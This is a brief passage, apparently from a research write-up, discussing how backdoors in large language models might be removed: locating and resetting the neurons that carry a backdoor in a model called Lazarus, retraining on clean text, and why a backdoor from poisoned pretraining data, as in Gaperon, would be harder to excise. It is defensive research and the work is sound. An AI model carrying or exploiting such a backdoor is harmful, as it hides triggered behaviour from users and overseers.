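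None of the repairs described above applies all three steps to a text-generating model with billions of parameters, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. Lazarus would be a convenient first test, because the experimenter knows which neurons carry the backdoor. She could check whether a search finds them, reset them, retrain on clean text, and run the retuning test. Removing a backdoor that came from poisoned pretraining data, such as Gaperon's, would be harder, because the heads that respond to the trigger may be the same ones the model uses to write French.
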